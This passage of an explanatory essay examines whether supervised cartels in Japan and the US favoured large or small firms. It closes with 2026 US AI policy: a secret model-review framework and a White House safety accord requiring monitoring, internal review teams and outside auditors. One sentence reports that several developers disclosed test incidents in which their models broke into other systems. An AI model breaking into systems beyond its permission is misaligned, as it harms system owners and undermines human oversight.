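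MITI then made the exclusion official by announcing that Japan would allow gasoline imports, but only by domestic refiners. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Rule Relaxed Only for Domestic Refiners* that station owners and trading companies would still be unable to import. Refiners had little reason to import cheap gasoline that would compete with their own, and people in the industry expected imports of no more than 5 percent of demand at first. Legislators extended the law's term from five years to ten during its passage, and it took effect in January 1986.

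MITI argued that it had to keep supplies stable as demand for different oil products changed. Stability matters to a country that imports nearly all its oil, but that does not explain why a refiner could import a cargo of gasoline and Sato could not. Sato blamed political donations from the big oil companies and officials' hopes of later jobs with them. He offered no proof in his interview with Reason, a libertarian magazine sympathetic to his case. The minister's letter and the refiners-only rule are better supported because other news organizations reported them, while Sato is the only source for the pressure on the bank.

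Import rules were only part of the system Lions faced. *Japan's Deregulation Under Threat*, in the Oil & Gas Journal, reports that MITI dropped its gasoline quotas in 1988, allowed new filling stations to be built from 1989, and in 1992 ended quotas on how much crude oil refineries could process. The gasoline import law lasted until April 1996, when even supermarkets could apply to import, according to the journal's *Japan's refiner marketers headed for big shakeout after deregulation*.

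The law protected refiners from importers for ten years, which is strong evidence of a barrier to entry. It is weaker evidence that the largest refiners gained at the expense of the smallest, because every domestic refiner could import and none had to compete with cheaper importers.

### Grievances against large customers and buyers

Many of the small-firm complaints that reached the Fair Trade Commission had little to do with cartels. In 1954 the Commission declared it unfair to wholesalers for department stores to demand price reductions after delivery, return unsold goods, or make suppliers provide shop staff. Large contractors also commonly paid their subcontractors late, and the Japanese parliament passed a special law to address this, which the Commission enforced.

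Some of the Commission's cases did involve cartels that shut firms out. In 1959 it issued rules for shipping conferences, which are agreements among shipping lines on rates and service. The rules prohibited conferences from unreasonably refusing to admit a line and from retaliating against customers who used ships outside the conference. The Commission also made 34 decisions against trade associations between May 1953 and July 1963. The law prohibited associations from limiting the number of firms in a trade, but Ariga and Rieke do not say how many of the decisions were about entry. The Commission did not order an association to dissolve in any of the 34 cases, though it could have.

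The scrap cartels put the burden on suppliers. Besides the agreement among the eight blast-furnace companies, there were separate agreements among 14 makers of special steel, 20 companies around Osaka and 30 around Tokyo. Each set a price, quantity and method for buying scrap. The two regional cartels probably included smaller mills with electric furnaces, which make steel mainly from scrap. These mills would have shared in the gains, while scrap dealers had to accept a lower price or look for a buyer outside the cartels.

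Small electric-furnace mills had a different problem when MITI began arranging capacity cuts in their industry. A company with ten furnaces can cut its capacity by 20 percent by closing two, but a mill with only one furnace must either be exempted or shut down. Officials can exempt small firms or have the others compensate those that close, but then the larger companies have a reason to complain.

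### Agreements that protected small firms

Small suppliers can respond to a powerful customer by bargaining together, and Japanese law encouraged this. Porter and Sakakibara name it as one of the government's purposes in exempting small businesses. Small-business cartels were also the most durable. Of the 604 that existed under the 1957 act in March 1972, 334 were more than five years old. All 123 cartels of barbers, laundries, beauty parlors and similar services were also more than five years old. Most recession cartels, by contrast, ended within a year.

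The cartels' long life suggests that their members were satisfied, or at least that too few objected to end them. Consumers had more reason to complain, and by 1964 critics were pointing out that prices had risen in the services with cartels. A laundry owner who wanted to cut prices would have been in much the same position as Jacob Maged, the New Jersey tailor, because officials could bind the laundry to the cartel's limits whether or not it had joined.

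The number of small-business cartels also depended on events outside Japan. Iyori attributes an increase in 1972 to an agreement with the United States to restrict textile exports. Importing countries also required many of the export cartels. Porter and Sakakibara add that one purpose of export cartels was to stop smaller companies from "dumping" goods abroad at low prices, so these agreements could restrain small firms even when most members were small.

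The best evidence that officials spared small firms in heavy industry comes from the coordinated plant closings that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. A 1978 law allowed cartels to scrap equipment in depressed industries, and 25 had been formed under it by 1982, compared with eight recession cartels in the same period. In shipbuilding, the largest yards reportedly made steeper cuts than smaller ones, which would have moved business toward the smaller yards if orders were spread evenly across the remaining capacity. For example, if the largest yards had 60 percent of the industry's capacity and cut theirs by 40 percent while the rest cut theirs by 20 percent, the largest yards' share would fall to about 53 percent.

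The formula did not favor the biggest companies, and planners may have had practical reasons for this. A large shipbuilder could close one of several docks and probably had other businesses that could take on the workers, whereas closing a small yard might have ruined a town.

### Capacity cuts in the cement industry

Cement is the best-documented case because Okazaki and colleagues give the cut for every company. In 1984 MITI approved a plan to scrap about 30 million of the industry's 129 million tons of annual capacity. The companies negotiated their individual cuts with MITI and had finished by January 1985. A second plan, which MITI authorized in 1988, removed another 10.7 million tons. Adding up the company figures shows how the burden fell by size:

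| Round and companies | Capacity before (million tons) | Share scrapped |
|---|---|---|
| First round, six largest | 81.7 | About 23% |
| First round, all others | About 44 | About 23% |
| Second round, six largest | 63.1 | About 16% |
| Second round, all others | 34.8 | About 2% |

In the first round, large and small companies as groups scrapped the same share of their capacity, but the cuts varied widely within each group. Chichibu Cement scrapped 46.5 percent of its capacity and Ube Kosan 3.3 percent, though the two had started at almost the same size. Among the smaller companies, the cuts ranged from nothing at Hachinohe to 42.3 percent at Mitsui Kozan. Companies that scrapped less paid those that scrapped more.

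These cuts also hurt companies less than their size suggests, because 25 million of the 30 million tons came from equipment that was not operating. A company could therefore make a large cut without losing a sale. The second round is a better test because all the capacity cut was operating. Sixteen of the 23 companies cut nothing. Of the seven that made cuts, six were the industry's largest, but the seventh was a small company, Karita Cement, which gave up almost 40 percent of its capacity.

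Okazaki and colleagues tested whether the closures let the companies charge more. They estimated how strongly demand responded to price in each region and used this to calculate each company's markup, the gap between its price and the cost of producing one more ton. Markups did not rise noticeably in either round. During the second, the share of capacity in use at the remaining plants rose by about 6 to 15 percentage points, so the industry could supply the same customers from fewer plants. The companies also tended to close their least productive plants, as they had before the program.

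The markup estimates depend on an assumption about how the companies were competing. If they had been colluding all along, a new agreement might not have raised markups much further. Okazaki and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming the companies had always held output 5 percent below the competitive level, and got essentially the same result. They also warn that slightly larger cuts could have left the industry unable to meet demand, which would have given the companies more power over prices. Demand grew soon afterward, and in 1991 the companies faced shortages and asked MITI to release them from the plan.

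The study does not measure how the cuts changed the market shares of large and small firms, or whether any firms that wanted to enter the market stayed out. The cement market was shrinking, so it was not very attractive to newcomers anyway. Customers fared worse in a later American case. After September 11, 2001, the US government let two Hawaiian airlines coordinate how many seats they offered. Okazaki and colleagues cite Kamita's finding that fares stayed high for two and a half years after this permission ended, until a new competitor arrived.

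### New firms under the interwar cartels

Japan's interwar cartels are useful for studying entry because the economy was growing and no strong antitrust law prevented collusion. Government support for cartels grew in this period. Porter and Sakakibara describe a 1931 law that let the government compel every firm in an industry to join a cartel if more than two-thirds of them requested it. But many of the earlier agreements were private, so they show what happens when a cartel raises profits and the state does not keep newcomers out.

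Japan's cartels between the wars were effective, at least for a time. Tetsuji Okazaki (2009), in *戦間期日本における産業構造変化と産業組織*, a study of industrial structure in that period, found that industries with cartels were more profitable. In cotton spinning, official cutbacks by the spinners' association reduced monthly output by about 7 percent of its average level.

Yet large firms did not come to dominate. Across manufacturing, the four largest firms in each industry employed an average of 26.2 percent of its workers in 1919 and 23.1 percent in 1936. The number of companies making finished steel rose from 12 in 1917 to 45 in 1935. From 1926 to 1933, as cartels spread through the steel industry, the companies ranked fifth and below raised their share of output from 26.7 to 40.6 percent. Most of the share they gained had belonged to the largest producer, the state-owned Yawata Steel Works, whose share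 fell from about 53 to 35 percent.

Okazaki argues that the cartels helped newcomers by holding prices up, which let more firms survive and made entry more attractive. The spinners' association also made concessions to its small members. In the 1927–29 cutback, it exempted each company's first 30,000 spindles, so a small mill could keep running at full capacity while a large one idled part of its plant.

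A drawback of this protection was that it made productivity matter less to a firm's survival. Of the 45 spinning companies in business in 1914, 21 had closed or merged by 1924, and the less productive ones were the most likely to go. In the next ten years only 13 of 55 disappeared, and productivity no longer clearly affected which ones survived.

The steel figures should be read with some caution because Yawata was a government enterprise that deliberately left certain products to private companies, which a private market leader might not have done. Japanese steelmakers were also replacing imports, which left room for new firms with or without a cartel. Concentration within individual industries was already falling between 1902 and 1919, before most of the cartels existed. Okazaki's evidence is therefore better at showing that cartels don't always entrench the largest firms than at showing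 that cartels caused the decline in concentration.

In 1963, near the height of the legal cartels, Japanese industry was still no more concentrated than American industry. Caves and Uekusa found that the four largest firms had an average share of 35.4 percent in Japanese industries and 40.9 percent in American ones, weighted by industry size. The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the cartels, but it doesn't suggest that they had driven out small firms on a large scale.

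### How much force ministry guidance had

All these complaints assume that official support gave a cartel real power. Miwa and Ramseyer dispute this for cartels that relied on MITI's informal guidance. In their view, MITI usually had no legal means of punishing a company that ignored it, and few subsidies to offer one that obeyed. If a company objected and carried on, MITI would have to take formal action, which the company could challenge in court.

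They support this with several cases. MITI never punished Idemitsu. When it tried a few years later to use its trade powers to enforce an unrelated policy, the Tokyo District Court ruled this illegal. MITI's approval didn't protect companies from the law either, since courts convicted oil companies that had fixed prices under its supervision in the 1970s. Sanko Steamship refused government loans from the mid-1950s because they came with controls. It became the fastest-growing company in its industry, and its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973.

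Yoshikawa considers guidance more effective. He writes that companies often feared unfavorable treatment later if they refused to follow it. He also counts the Sumitomo Metals dispute as a victory for MITI, whereas Miwa and Ramseyer count it as a defeat. But he says that guidance to form a cartel was usually "exactly what entrepreneurs want." If so, the fact that most companies complied does not show that MITI could have forced them to.

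Part of the disagreement may be about dates. In 1952 MITI could credibly threaten a spinning mill because the ministry controlled the foreign currency needed to import raw cotton. The share of imports free of restrictions rose from 44 percent in 1960 to 92 percent by 1963, so a threat to withhold materials would have frightened many more companies in the early 1950s than in the mid-1960s. Some of the clearest court rulings against informal pressure came only in the 1980s, so a company in 1960 could not have been sure that a judge would protect it.

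If Miwa and Ramseyer are right, quotas set by guidance were mostly private agreements with official approval, and they could hold back a growing company only as long as it chose to cooperate. Guidance alone would therefore have been unlikely to entrench the largest members for long, at least in industries with a determined challenger. The members who wanted the limits, not the ministry, would also have been mainly responsible for any harm to their rivals.

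Their argument does not apply to powers written into law. Officials could legally fine an outsider that ignored a small-business cartel, or refuse permission for a new refinery. From 1986 a statute kept filling-station owners from importing gasoline, however persistent they were.

Informal pressure may also have worked better on small firms than on large ones. Idemitsu had its own refinery and tankers, so it could keep selling while it argued with MITI. Sato needed a bank loan to pay for his gasoline, and if his account is accurate, a request from the minister to the bank was enough to stop him.

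## Why some supervised cartels favor large members and others small ones

Neither the American nor the Japanese cartels consistently favored firms of one size. The largest American steel producers could veto any change to their industry's code because votes were based on sales. Small druggists, however, won a minimum price from the NRA. In Japan, most legal cartels were made up of small businesses, and when shipbuilders cut capacity, the largest yards reportedly made the steepest cuts.

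Economists have described several ways a common rule can help the biggest firms in an industry, and have also explained why small firms sometimes do better in a cartel than their output would suggest. Which effect is stronger depends largely on details of the rules, such as how a quota is calculated or whether a firm can stay out.

### When a higher wage helps a large employer

One of the main arguments about large firms came out of a dispute in which a small mining company accused the United Mine Workers and the large coal operators of conspiring to drive small companies out of business, partly by imposing the same wage terms on everyone. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law could still apply if a union and the large operators agreed to impose the same labor terms on a whole industry. The ruling addressed the law and did not establish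 that the conspiracy had taken place.

Williamson (1968), in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, used the case to explain why a large company might want to pay higher wages. According to the summary in *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry*, his crucial point was that a newcomer uses more labor than an established firm to produce the same output, so a wage increase hurts the newcomer more.

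In an invented example, a large mechanized mine needs one hour of labor to produce a ton of coal, and a small mine needs two. A new contract raises wages by $1 an hour, which adds $1 a ton to costs at the large mine and $2 at the small one. Small mines then produce less coal, so the price rises by $1.50 a ton. The large mine now earns 50 cents more on each ton, and the small mine earns 50 cents less. The large mines don't need to agree on a price for this to happen.

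Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, turned the idea into a general theory. They compare it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim, and it profits only later, if the victim leaves. Raising a competitor's costs can pay immediately, even if the competitor survives. In simplified notation, a rule benefits a large firm that keeps its output the same if

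k × R > L

where R is the increase in its rivals' cost of producing one more ton and L is the increase in its own average cost. The fraction k is the part of the rivals' cost increase that ends up in the market price. In the coal example, R is $2, L is $1 and k is three-quarters.

If coal buyers can easily switch to oil, k might be only a quarter, so the price would rise by 50 cents and the large mine would lose money too. The fraction k is also low when the rivals supply little of the market, because their costs hardly affect the price. A tiny competitor is therefore a poor target for this strategy, unless the large firm expects it to grow.

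Higher costs don't always hurt small firms. Salop and Scheffman point out that if something else keeps newcomers out and buyers have few alternatives, the price can rise by more than average costs. Large and small firms could then both profit from a rule that raises their costs, at their customers' expense.

The NRA's minimum wages could have worked as Williamson described only in trades where small firms relied more on hired labor than large ones did. They gave an advantage to a tailor without employees, like Jacob Maged.

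### A compliance cost that does not grow with sales

Some costs, such as safety tests and paperwork, barely depend on how much a firm produces. If a rule costs $5 million a year to follow, the cost is 0.05 percent of sales for a firm selling $10 billion a year and 10 percent for one selling $50 million. If both made a profit of 8 percent of sales before the rule, the large firm's profit falls from $800 million to $795 million, while the small firm goes from a $4 million profit to a $1 million loss.

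*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can gain from a rule that raises fixed costs, even when its competitor is the same size and pays the same amount. For example, a market might earn a single firm $90 million a year before fixed costs, or two competing firms $40 million each. With fixed costs of $10 million each, the two firms make $30 million apiece. A new rule that raises each firm's fixed costs to $40 million would leave neither with a profit if both stayed. If one left, the other would make $50 million, which is $20 million more than before the rule.

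It isn't obvious which of two identical firms would leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that the firm that pushed for the rule has shown it plans to stay, since it would make no sense to raise its own costs and then quit. Its rival should therefore leave. The survivor may even be the less efficient firm, as long as the difference isn't too large. Hviid and Olczak therefore warn officials to be careful when a company argues for a rule that seems against its own interests.

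Officials can avoid much of this by charging firms in proportion to their sales, as the New York poultry code did for its running costs. They can also exempt firms below a certain size, which protects small firms but can penalize growth. Suppose the $5 million rule applies only to companies with sales of $100 million or more. A company that sells $99 million at an 8 percent margin makes about $7.9 million. If it grows to $110 million, it makes $8.8 million before the cost of compliance and $3.8 million after it. It would need sales of about $162 million to match its old profit. Existing small firms may be content with such a rule, and so may the largest ones, since it discourages the firms most likely to challenge them.

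### How a quota can shrink a growing firm

A quota can also favor established firms without an explicit rule about size. If a cartel limits each member to 80 percent of its average output over the past three years, a firm that made 100 tons every year can make 80. A firm that grew from 10 tons to 20 and then 40 has an average of 23.3 tons, so its quota is about 19 tons, less than half of its current output. A declining firm that made 160, 130 and then 100 tons gets a quota of 104 and doesn't have to cut production.

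If the market contained only the stable firm and the growing one, the growing firm's share would fall from 29 percent to 19 percent. A quota based only on the latest year would give it 32 tons and leave its share unchanged. A small firm with steady sales would keep its share under either formula. A quota that also counts earlier years therefore favors the largest members only where the smaller firms are the ones growing. In Japan's oil industry, the aggrieved firm, Idemitsu, was already large.

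### Votes, money and the political weight of small firms

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that government control changes the balance of power within an industry. In an unregulated market, a firm influences price and output roughly in proportion to its share of production. When politicians make the decisions, they also consider each firm's political strength, which gives small firms more influence than their output alone would. Stigler therefore expected small firms to receive larger quotas than would minimize the industry's total costs, especially in industries with many firms.

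In his account, an industry gets favorable rules by offering politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. A few large firms can provide the money, but thousands of small firms can offer many more votes.

Large numbers alone may not be enough to win a group favorable regulation, however. Stigler tested whether an occupation's size affected how early American states began to license it. Across 11 occupations taken together, including barbers and pharmacists, size had no significant effect. Occupations concentrated in large cities tended to get licensing earlier, and Stigler suspected this was because they were easier to organize. The druggists of 1933 were numerous and had active associations.

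Stigler's theory does not imply that small firms always win, since he also thought more concentrated industries could spend more on lobbying. A ProMarket essay written 50 years after his article argued that he overclaimed in saying that industries acquire regulation "as a rule." His claim that small firms "almost always" receive generous quotas deserves similar caution, because he illustrates it with a single table, on oil refineries.

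### Who pays to keep the price up

Small firms can also gain because large ones bear most of the cost of restricting output. Olson's encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008), on the theory he published in 1965, starts from the fact that a higher price benefits every firm in the market, including those that did not help to raise it.

Suppose a higher price would be worth $100 million a year to an industry, and the output cuts needed to get it would cost $20 million in lost profit. A firm with half the market would gain $50 million, so it would make the cuts even if it had to bear the whole cost. A firm with 5 percent of the market would gain only $5 million, so it would not. The large firm therefore pays the whole cost for half the benefit, and the small firms pay nothing.

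Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and wrote that it was evident in cartels as well as in military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) had supported the claim with data from NATO and the United Nations. "Exploitation" is a little misleading, because the large firm in the example still gains $30 million, more than any other member. But its share of sales falls as it cuts output, so a cartel can make its largest member both richer and less dominant.

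A firm outside the cartel can gain even more. In another example, ten equal firms each sell 100 tons at $10 a ton. Each ton costs $8 to produce, so each firm makes $200. Eight of them form a cartel and cut their output to 75 tons each, which raises the price to $12. Each member now makes $300. The two outsiders make $400 each without cutting output, and they may earn more if they expand.

*On the stability of collusive price leadership*, by d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, also found that outsiders receive a disproportionate share of a cartel's benefits, assuming that they treat the price as given. According to *Stable cartels with Cournot fringe*, the result can change if outsiders realize that their own sales push the price down and therefore sell less. In that model, if five or fewer of ten equal firms form a cartel, each member earns more than each outsider. Staying out is therefore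 most attractive when the cartel already includes most of the industry.

Whether a cartel favors large or small members, its members have good reason to worry about outsiders. *Type of Goods and Collective Action* recounts Olson's view that groups of sellers want as few members as possible but also want everyone to take part, since a single holdout can usually take all the benefits.

Olson's argument can reverse when a cartel has power over outsiders. The NRA's codes bound every firm in a trade, so a small steelmaker could not legally ignore the rules and still enjoy the higher price. The largest producers therefore did not have to carry the burden for everyone else or offer small producers better terms. In Japan, a small firm could legally ignore a recession cartel, so the larger members had more reason to make concessions, like the exemption that had protected small cotton mills in the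 1920s.

Olson was less optimistic about newcomers. He argued that large groups stay organized by rewarding members who contribute or punishing those who don't. An established trade association can do this, for example by providing insurance or technical publications only to its members. Companies hoping to enter a cartelized industry almost never have anything similar. Olson concluded that collective action generally favors those already established, even though small members may get a good deal inside a particular cartel.

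### Airline routes and oil imports

Stigler tested these ideas on whole industries in his best-known examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, had not allowed a single new trunk line, or major long-distance carrier, between its creation in 1938 and his 1971 article. Government subsidies gave the existing airlines another reason to want few competitors. They received $1.5 billion for "air mail" through 1968, even if they did not carry mail. Stigler argued that they had quickly moved away from competitive bidding for mail contracts to avoid sharing this money with new rivals.

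Thirty-three years without a new trunk airline is strong evidence that regulation entrenched the existing airlines as a group. It doesn't show whether the largest gained at the expense of the smallest, which would require knowing each airline's share of traffic. Stigler also doesn't say how many companies applied to start a trunk line.

He does give such figures for interstate trucking, where companies also needed federal permission to enter. By the time he wrote, the government was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year. But the number of carriers had fallen from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though freight had grown immensely. A licensed carrier could add trucks without a new license, so existing companies could carry the additional freight that newcomers might have carried. The quotas in the pencil makers' draft code would have prevented such expansion.

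The oil import quotas of 1959 favored small refineries. The smallest, which used up to 10,000 barrels of oil a day, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used. The percentage fell steadily with size, to 3.8 percent for refineries using 300,000 barrels or more. If foreign oil were a hypothetical $1 a barrel cheaper than domestic oil, the quotas would be worth 11.4 cents per barrel processed to the smallest refineries and 3.8 cents to the largest. The new system also limited the largest refineries to 75.7 percent of the quotas they had held under an earlier voluntary plan.

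This is good evidence that small firms can win better terms than their size would suggest, including in one of the country's most politically powerful industries. But it doesn't show that small refineries gained market share, because they may have had higher costs that the quotas only partly offset.

According to Stigler, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, but the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. His explanation works only if new refineries could not easily obtain quotas, and the percentages for existing refineries do not show whether that was so.

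If he was right, a rule can benefit small members and still keep newcomers out. Japan's gasoline import law worked similarly. It treated small refiners like large ones but excluded filling-station owners.

### Six conditions that affect who gains

The theories and cases point to six features of a cartel that help determine which firms it favors:

| Condition | Better for the largest members | Better for small members |
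|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | Votes in proportion to sales | One vote per firm, or enough seats for small firms |
| Basis of quotas | Output over several past years, if smaller rivals are growing | Recent output, or an exempt minimum for every firm |
| Control of entry | Newcomers need permission, but members can expand freely | Limits on new capacity also apply to large members |
| Exemptions by size | Every firm pays the same fixed cost | Small firms are exempt or pay in proportion to sales |
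| Small firms' political numbers | Few small firms, or poorly organized ones | Many small firms with an active association |
| Power over outsiders | Large members write rules that bind everyone | Small firms can stay out, or can bind larger rivals |

The voting rule and the power to bind outsiders have the greatest effect together. Allocating votes by sales would have mattered less in steel if small producers could have rejected the code and carried on as before. The drug code also bound everyone, but small druggists held seats on its governing council and were numerous enough to influence the NRA politically.

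Japanese law, unlike the American codes, gave power over non-members to small-business cartels but not to the recession cartels that big manufacturers typically formed. This probably explains much of the difference between the two countries, although some large Japanese companies also benefited from import controls and from laws for particular industries.

The conditions can affect one another. Well-organized small firms can use their political influence to obtain better voting rules, exemptions and quotas, so it can be hard to tell which condition made the difference. A rule adopted for practical reasons can also happen to help small firms, as may have been the case with Japan's shipbuilding cuts.

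The conditions can also conflict. Small American lumber mills outnumbered large ones, but the lumber code's quotas still favored older mills over newer ones. Mills not yet built were in the weakest position because they had no vote and no past output, and their future owners had no reason to belong to a lumber association.

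## The 2026 US review framework and White House accord for AI

In 2026 the Trump administration made two safety arrangements with AI companies. A framework lets officials examine powerful models before release, and in a short accord six companies promised to monitor their models and hire outside auditors. Neither arrangement is a cartel, because neither fixes prices or limits output. But officials discussed both mainly with a few large companies, and critics of the framework complain, much as small manufacturers did in 1934, that it could entrench the leading companies.

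### The order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review framework "with AI developers." The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency led the work. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure defend their systems.

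The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. By this test, a start-up with a dangerous model is formally in the same position as Google.

Unlike the Recovery Act of 1933, Trump's order has no safeguard for small firms. It also gives companies no right they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer left out of the talks could not use the order to demand a place.

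Some companies tried to shape the order before Trump signed it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version. This shows that leading developers found the rule acceptable, but not that they wanted it to exclude anyone, since a shorter review is easier for every developer whose models qualify.

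### A rulebook that few developers have seen

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4, officials discussed the framework with companies at the White House.

Accounts differ on who took part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies." *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework was discussed. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally excluded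 smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. All three could be right if some smaller companies came to Washington but missed the main briefing. It is fairly clear that the largest developers knew the rules and most others did not.

Nolan's sources said the framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. One source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The sources also said companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and may have to limit their own employees' access to it during the review.

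Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. This could help companies trying to catch up. Suppose a leading developer finishes a closed model 90 days before a competitor finishes an equally good open-weight one. If only the leader waits 30 days for a review, it has the market to itself for 60 days instead of 90.

Some open-weight developers nevertheless worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. A completed review could then work like the NRA's Blue Eagle emblem. But customers can favor reviewed models only if they know which models were reviewed, so the effect would be weak if the government and the companies kept the results private.

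Twenty-eight organizations sent Trump a letter on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. Signers also included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" could affect market structure, help those companies capture their regulator, and entrench their models.

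The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* explains how secrecy could have this effect. Preparing for a review costs money, and a company that knows the criteria can design its model to meet them while others have to guess. The order reduces the problem somewhat, since any developer can ask whether a particular model is covered. But a developer planning its next several models would find an answer about one model less useful than knowing the criteria.

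All the signers were advocacy groups, so their letter is an argument about what secrecy might do, not evidence that any small developer has lost business. The Darrow Board at least heard from the small firms themselves.

By early September the administration had not publicly explained the secrecy. The Next Web suggests that security is the best argument for it, because a published framework could show hostile governments what reviewers check and what they miss. It reasonably replies that officials could publish who conducts the reviews, and on what timetable, without revealing the tests. Its claim that the coalition ignored the security argument is less fair, because the signers accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

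Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked for the framework and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, and in early September it sued to obtain them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site.

### The models the government held back

The framework is voluntary, and Trump's order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. But the government has other powers, and on June 12, ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government let the models return on July 1. Forlini reports that it first worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.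 In October an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a de facto licensing system.

These cases are strong evidence against simple favoritism toward leading developers. Anthropic was one of them and had just praised the order, yet its best models were unavailable for almost three weeks. Because officials were mainly worried about the most capable models, the burden fell on the companies that made them.

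A burden on the leading companies does not necessarily help newcomers, however. Anthropic had other models to sell and enough staff to work through the government's concerns. A start-up that built a model powerful enough to worry officials might not survive the same interruption if that model were its only product.

Officials could also use this discretion to favor one large company over another. When Anthropic's models became unavailable, its customers' obvious alternatives were other leading developers. Anthropic also had political enemies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. But the government also restricted an OpenAI release, and it let Anthropic's models return after security work, so safety seems a more likely motive than politics.

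### How Meta's chief executive drafted the accord

Leading developers had more control over the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because the head of one of them drafted it. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In early September, officials were considering two designs for an AI regulator, both to be run by industry, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly called Trump about a proposed regulator.

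*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the accord's origins. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. He discussed it with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on September 29. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

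NRA codes also started as industry drafts, but they went to public hearings before approval. The accord went from an idea at a dinner to Trump's signature in about a week.

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control these companies should have:

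- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models did this during testing.

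Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord. Reports at the time called Musk's company xAI, but the White House later listed it as SpaceX. Trump boasted that "the biggest people in the world" had signed, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign.

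The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Who will write and enforce the standards

The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the six companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will do three things by December 31, 2026: form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place and will aim to have its independent board committee meet and review compliance.

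The six companies will apparently write these standards themselves. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls them internal, which suggests each company will have its own. But the companies also promised in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may agree on a common text. The reported terms give neither officials nor other developers a vote.

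Separate standards would do little to exclude anyone, but they might not improve safety much either, because a company could choose weak controls and its auditor could truthfully report that they worked as designed. A common standard could be stricter and easier for outsiders to judge. It could also do more harm to companies that had no part in writing it, especially if customers or legislators began to treat it as a requirement.

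Legislation is the most likely way for the standards to reach companies that never signed. The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Congress could then require every developer, perhaps above a size threshold, to follow a standard that six large companies had written for themselves. Similarly, the steel producers' own draft of their code became binding on the whole industry.

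For now, a developer outside the accord can ignore it, as a Japanese manufacturer could ignore a recession cartel, and save the cost of an auditor. Published accounts describe no procedure for joining, although Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was one "the whole industry could come to." A company that joins after January will probably have to accept standards that others have already chosen, or persuade them to start again.

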